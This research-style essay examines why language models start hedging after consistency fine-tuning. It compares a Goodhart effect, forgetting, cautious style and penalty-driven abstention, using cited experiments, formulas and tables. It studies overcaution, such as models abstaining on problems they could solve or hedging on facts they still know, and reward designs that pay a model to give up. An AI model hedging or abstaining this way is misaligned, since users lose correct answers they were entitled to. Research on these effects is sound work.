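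Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested when a model prefers the truth in contradictory text. He trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every error his generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability. When the errors were random, the largest main model (86 million parameters) gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

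These models are tiny, and they favored the truth over one false rule of a different design. Still, a popular myth is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, because people repeat it in much the same form. A base model's confidence in the myth may therefore measure little more than how often people repeat it.

The base model's answer can also depend on exactly when pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed checkpoints of Olmo 3 and another open model a few labeled claims, some obviously true and some obviously false, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. Accuracy rose and fell between nearby checkpoints, although scores on standard tests stayed stable. In a related arithmetic test, where the example answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fell from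 81% to 0% and returned to 81.7% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced these swings but did not remove them.

The best reply to this objection is that it applies to a recognizable minority of questions. On ordinary trivia, Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.019 to 0.045 for base models, compared with 0.251 to 0.395 for tuned ones. The date of Krakatoa's eruption is ordinary trivia, with no competing popular myth. But a low average error on trivia doesn't show that a model is well calibrated on the myths within it, and on open questions nobody knows which confident answers are myths.

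An answer key for similar questions would settle whether the base model's confidence is justified. If the model is right on only 60% of the questions about misconceptions that it answers with 0.9 confidence, its confidence is not evidence against a hedge on such a question. Without a key, the investigator can test the question on several neighboring pretraining checkpoints and drop it if the preferred answer keeps changing. This catches unstable answers but not a myth that every checkpoint gives as its answer.

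### A fact lost in fine-tuning

A model that has forgotten the date of an eruption should say so. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how often this sort of loss happens. They compared models before and after almost 30 training runs and counted the multiple-choice questions that went from right to wrong. Some answers are right only by luck, so they subtracted the number of such changes that guessing would produce:

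$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1},\; 0\right)$$

Here $F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are accuracy before and after training, and $k$ is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 15% of the answers go from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 percentage points, of that 15%, which leaves 13 points of real change.

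Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, where an investigator would most often look for new hedges. But Harmon and colleagues warn that a model may answer wrongly after training without having lost the knowledge. For example, some models trained on code answered with numbers when the test required letters, or put the answer inside a program.

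Other studies also distinguish knowing a fact from producing it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model ranked the right answer perfectly by internal measures but was very unlikely to write it even once in repeated sampling. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that models can recall some of this hidden knowledge only when the question resembles the training text. *CapTrack* (2026) found that post-training for law and medicine degraded models' robustness and default behavior more than their stored knowledge. Hedging is a default behavior, so a model could easily start to hedge about a fact it still knows.

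The investigator can test whether the model still knows the date without inviting a hedge. They can compare the probabilities of fixed candidate answers, reverse the question and ask which volcano had a great eruption in 1883, or ask something that requires the date, such as how many years after the eruption the *Titanic* sank. If the model answers "29", it still knows the date. A failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may know the date and fail to use it. The base model needs the same tests to show that it could pass them.

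If the model has lost the fact, the hedge is warranted, but the training has still done harm. A control run without the consistency objective would show whether that objective or ordinary fine-tuning erased the fact.

### New reasons for doubt

A base model may be confident because its answer accounts for only one meaning of the question. After several example questions about American states, it may give "Atlanta" a probability of 0.95 as the answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" The trained model replies that the capital is Atlanta if the question means the state and Tbilisi if it means the country. The consistency objective may well have caused this new hedge. If some paraphrases in training pointed to the state and others to the country, covering both meanings every time would be the most consistent response. But the new reply is also better than the old one, so a hedge can come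 from the consistency objective without being a Goodhart effect.

A good reply to the objection is that a model can also find ambiguity where there is hardly any. *Honesty over Accuracy* gives an example in which a family adopts seven kittens, while one of its cats has three times as many and another has 12. The question is how many kittens the family now has, and the ordinary reading gives 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. With a penalty of 25 points for a wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "now" might be ambiguous and abstained.

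In another example, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a problem about two people's salaries was unclear, drafted "I don't know" and then answered 99,076.92. This was wrong according to the answer key, although it is correct if both salaries rose by 40%. The key must be based on a different reading of the problem or contain a mistake, so an investigator could not use it to judge whether abstaining would have been reasonable.

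Rewording a question to remove its ambiguity shows whether the model hedged because of the ambiguity or out of habit. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. If the model still hedges when asked specifically about the state, the ambiguity was not the reason. The wording of the original hedge can also help distinguish the two, because a useful clarification names the possible meanings instead of just saying "it depends".

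Facts that change over time need a different test. Suppose a base model names a country's prime minister with 0.98 confidence, and the office has a 15% chance of changing hands each year. Two years after the training data ends, the chance that the answer is still right is 0.98 × 0.85², or about 0.71. The base model may have been perfectly calibrated on its own text, which contains nothing from those two years. A later model that has learned from chat data that its information goes out of date has a good reason to hedge.

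Consistency training could make a model express existing caution about who holds office more often, even though it adds no news that should change the model's view. Adding a date to the question shows whether a hedge reflects this caution or a general habit of hedging. A hedge about the current prime minister should disappear when the question asks who held the office in June 2015, whereas a general habit would persist. The answer key also needs a date, or warranted hedges will be counted as hedges on correct answers. Neither ambiguity nor change over time can excuse a hedge about when Krakatoa erupted, since the question has one natural reading and the date will not change.

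### A contested moral question

On a question such as whether eating meat is wrong, a base model's confidence mainly reflects which opinions are common in its training text, so the second premise does not hold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes subjective advice and claims whose truth changes over time from its tests of calibration for factual claims.

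Many moral questions are arguably not seriously contested. A model that used to say that torturing an animal for fun is wrong, and now says that people hold different views, has become worse by almost anyone's standard. The investigator can test for this by mixing contested questions with ones on which people of very different outlooks agree. If hedging rises equally on both, the increase does not depend on whether people disagree. If it rises only on the contested ones, the model may have learned something worthwhile or may have learned to avoid certain topics.

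Surveys can show which moral questions people dispute, but not which answers are correct. Readers can judge whether the new replies set out the considerations on each side or merely avoid the question. Neither method measures error, so contested moral questions belong in a separate tally from questions with checkable answers.

### When a higher standard is reasonable

A model can start hedging without losing knowledge or gaining a new reason for doubt, because wrong answers are now penalized more heavily. Under the threshold rule, a model that loses $L$ points for a wrong answer and earns 1 for a right one should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. If that chance is 0.95, hedging is therefore rational only if $L$ is at least 19.

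Few people asking for the date of an eruption would consider a wrong year 19 times as bad as a right one is good. But if an abstention that suggests where to look is worth half a point, the confidence threshold for answering becomes $(L + 0.5)/(1 + L)$, where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and a penalty of 9 is enough to justify hedging at 0.95 confidence.

The reinforced-hesitation experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy*, from November 2025, show how much difference the penalty for wrong answers can make by itself. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same competition math problems. For each version, the last column of the table gives the no-penalty version's accuracy on the problems where the version in that row abstained in at least half of 16 attempts. The no-penalty version's accuracy on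 the whole set was 88.5%.

| Penalty | Threshold | Abstentions | Wrong answers | No-penalty version's accuracy on the abstained problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 13.0% | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75.2% |

With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 878 of 2,538 problems, and the no-penalty version got three-quarters of those right. Abstaining was still the better choice under the rule the model was trained on, because the no-penalty version's answers to those 878 problems would have scored 0.752 − 10 × 0.246, or about −1.7 points per problem. In a before-and-after table, the model would look severely over-conservative, because it abstained on about 29% of the problems the no-penalty version could solve.

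Some individual problems fit the rule less well. In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, the no-penalty version solved one puzzle on 87.5% of attempts. The version with a penalty of 10 always abstained on that puzzle, which is reasonable because 87.5% is below the 91% threshold. But it also abstained on 71.9% of attempts at another puzzle, which the no-penalty version had solved every time. Even a reward that uses correct answers and a fixed penalty therefore produces some hedges that the penalty doesn't justify.

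The results also depended on when the model was tested. During training with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% at step 80 and fell back to about 10% by step 300. Testing only a checkpoint from the middle of that run would have made the abstention look permanent.

Pure consistency training has no penalty for wrong answers, so it gives no incentive to raise the confidence threshold for answering without a hedge. This is a strong reply to the threshold objection if the developer changed nothing else, but it fails if the same run included instructions or examples from a setting such as medicine, where caution has a purpose.

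Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt offers a direct test of whether a high standard for answering explains the hedge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests announce a confidence target $t$, which corresponds to a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. An evaluator can then change the target and check whether the model's accuracy and errors change as they should. If the trained model still hedges on Krakatoa with a target of 0.5, while its candidate answers strongly favor 1883, a high standard is a poor explanation for the hedge.

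This test works only on models that respond to such targets, and many don't. Mohamadi, Wang and Li gave 11 leading models of the time prompts that stated penalties of up to 100 points, and none of the models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100. Training one math model on a mixture of stated penalties helped only a little. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 across the separately trained versions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer method for training models to follow such targets.

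*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that wording that praises caution or confident brevity can also change the mix of hedges and confident errors, even at the same difficulty. It recommends holding the tasks fixed and changing only the incentive. An investigator should try this first on questions where the model is known to be uncertain, to find out whether its hedging responds to incentives at all.

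The order in which hedges appear is another clue. A model with a single confidence threshold hedges on its least confident answers first. If it hedges at 0.95 confidence but still commits to answers on similar questions at 0.6, a single penalty can't explain the pattern.

### Rewards that pay a model to give up

The log-loss reward in Rewarding Doubt is not the only one that can make hedging profitable when developers mean only to improve calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyzed rewards for models that give an answer together with a confidence $c$. One family of rewards, based on the Brier score, pays $1 - k(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-kc^2$ for a wrong one. A model that has probability $p$ of being right, and honestly reports it, can expect to earn

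$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 1$ this equals $p^2$, which is never negative. With $k = 2$ it equals $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right then loses 0.08 points on average by trying to answer. It can score 0 instead by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, even though that reply counts as wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues proved a general condition for avoiding this problem. Honest confidence must maximize the expected reward, and at the lowest possible confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With $k = 2$, a right answer at that confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails the second requirement.

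They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed per question. The logarithmic reward is $1 + \ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

| Reward | Giving up pays when the chance of being right is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
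| Brier, k = 1 | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With $k = 2$, the model gave 16% fewer correct answers than the correctness-only version on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. The same reward barely lowered accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

Giving up whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5 matches the threshold rule for a penalty of 1, whether the developer chose that penalty or introduced it by accident. This matters for the Goodhart argument because the resulting hedges concentrate on hard questions and look like learned humility in both cases. The investigator has to look at the reward and at how the developer meant people to use the model to decide whether the standard changed for a good reason. None of these runs used a consistency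 objective, but the same problem could arise if a developer tried to discourage hedging by adding a badly designed confidence reward to such an objective.

### Other explanations and what they predict

The hard cases show that a new hedge may have causes other than a Goodhart effect or learned humility. The model may have forgotten the answer, raised its standard for committing to one, or picked up a cautious style from its training text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, so the style could change without any change in the model's knowledge or standards. The study of logic puzzles with an "Unknown" option showed that the format of a question can also trigger abstention.

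The table gives the main predictions for questions with checkable answers.

| Explanation | Base-confident, correct | Base-confident, wrong | Base-uncertain | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart effect | Hedging rises | Rises about as much | Often rises, especially where answers were scattered | Much smaller rise in a control run |
| Learned humility | Rises little | Rises a lot | Rises, mostly on questions the model gets wrong | Answers it still gives become more accurate |
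| Forgetting | Rises on the facts it has lost | May rise if it has lost the false belief too | May rise | Candidate answers and reversed questions also show the loss |
| Cautious style | Rises | Rises about as much | Rises | Similar rise after training on the same text without the objective |
| Higher standard | Rises little above the new threshold | Rises little above the new threshold | Rises most | Falls when the prompt states a low penalty, if the model responds to penalties |

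The first and fourth rows differ mainly in the control run, so an investigator without a control run cannot tell a Goodhart effect from a cautious style. Both can occur together when the consistency method itself selects the cautious replies that the model trains on.

The best way to tell humility from a Goodhart effect is to compare how often the new hedges fall on confident answers that were right and on those that were wrong. Hedging that follows the base model's confidence is weaker evidence, because a higher standard for confidence, a badly designed reward or simple pressure to make scattered answers agree can also produce it.

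### Why one hedge is weak evidence

The two invented models described earlier each hedged on 120 of 1,000 confidently answered questions, one selectively and the other indiscriminately. Both are equally likely to hedge on a question picked at random, so a single hedge gives no evidence about which model produced it if we don't know whether the base model's answer was right.

Checking a single hedge against an answer key helps only slightly in telling the selective model from the indiscriminate one. Two-thirds of the selective model's hedges replace correct answers, compared with 95% of the indiscriminate model's. If the Krakatoa hedge turns out to replace a correct answer, that multiplies the odds in favor of the indiscriminate model by 0.95/0.67, or about 1.4.

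Small likelihood ratios from independent questions multiply, so together they can provide strong evidence. For example, if the investigator checks 30 independent hedged questions and the base model was right on 28, that result is about 450 times as likely under indiscriminate hedging as under selective hedging. A cautious style could also explain the result, so the control run is still necessary, but humility of the kind in the example would be an unlikely explanation.

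This works only if the 30 questions are alike in the relevant ways. If 12 ask who currently holds some office and the hedges disappear when the question includes a date, only the other 18 help show whether the model hedges without reason. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Ten hedges about eruption dates may come from one learned phrase, so they should not count as ten separate observations.
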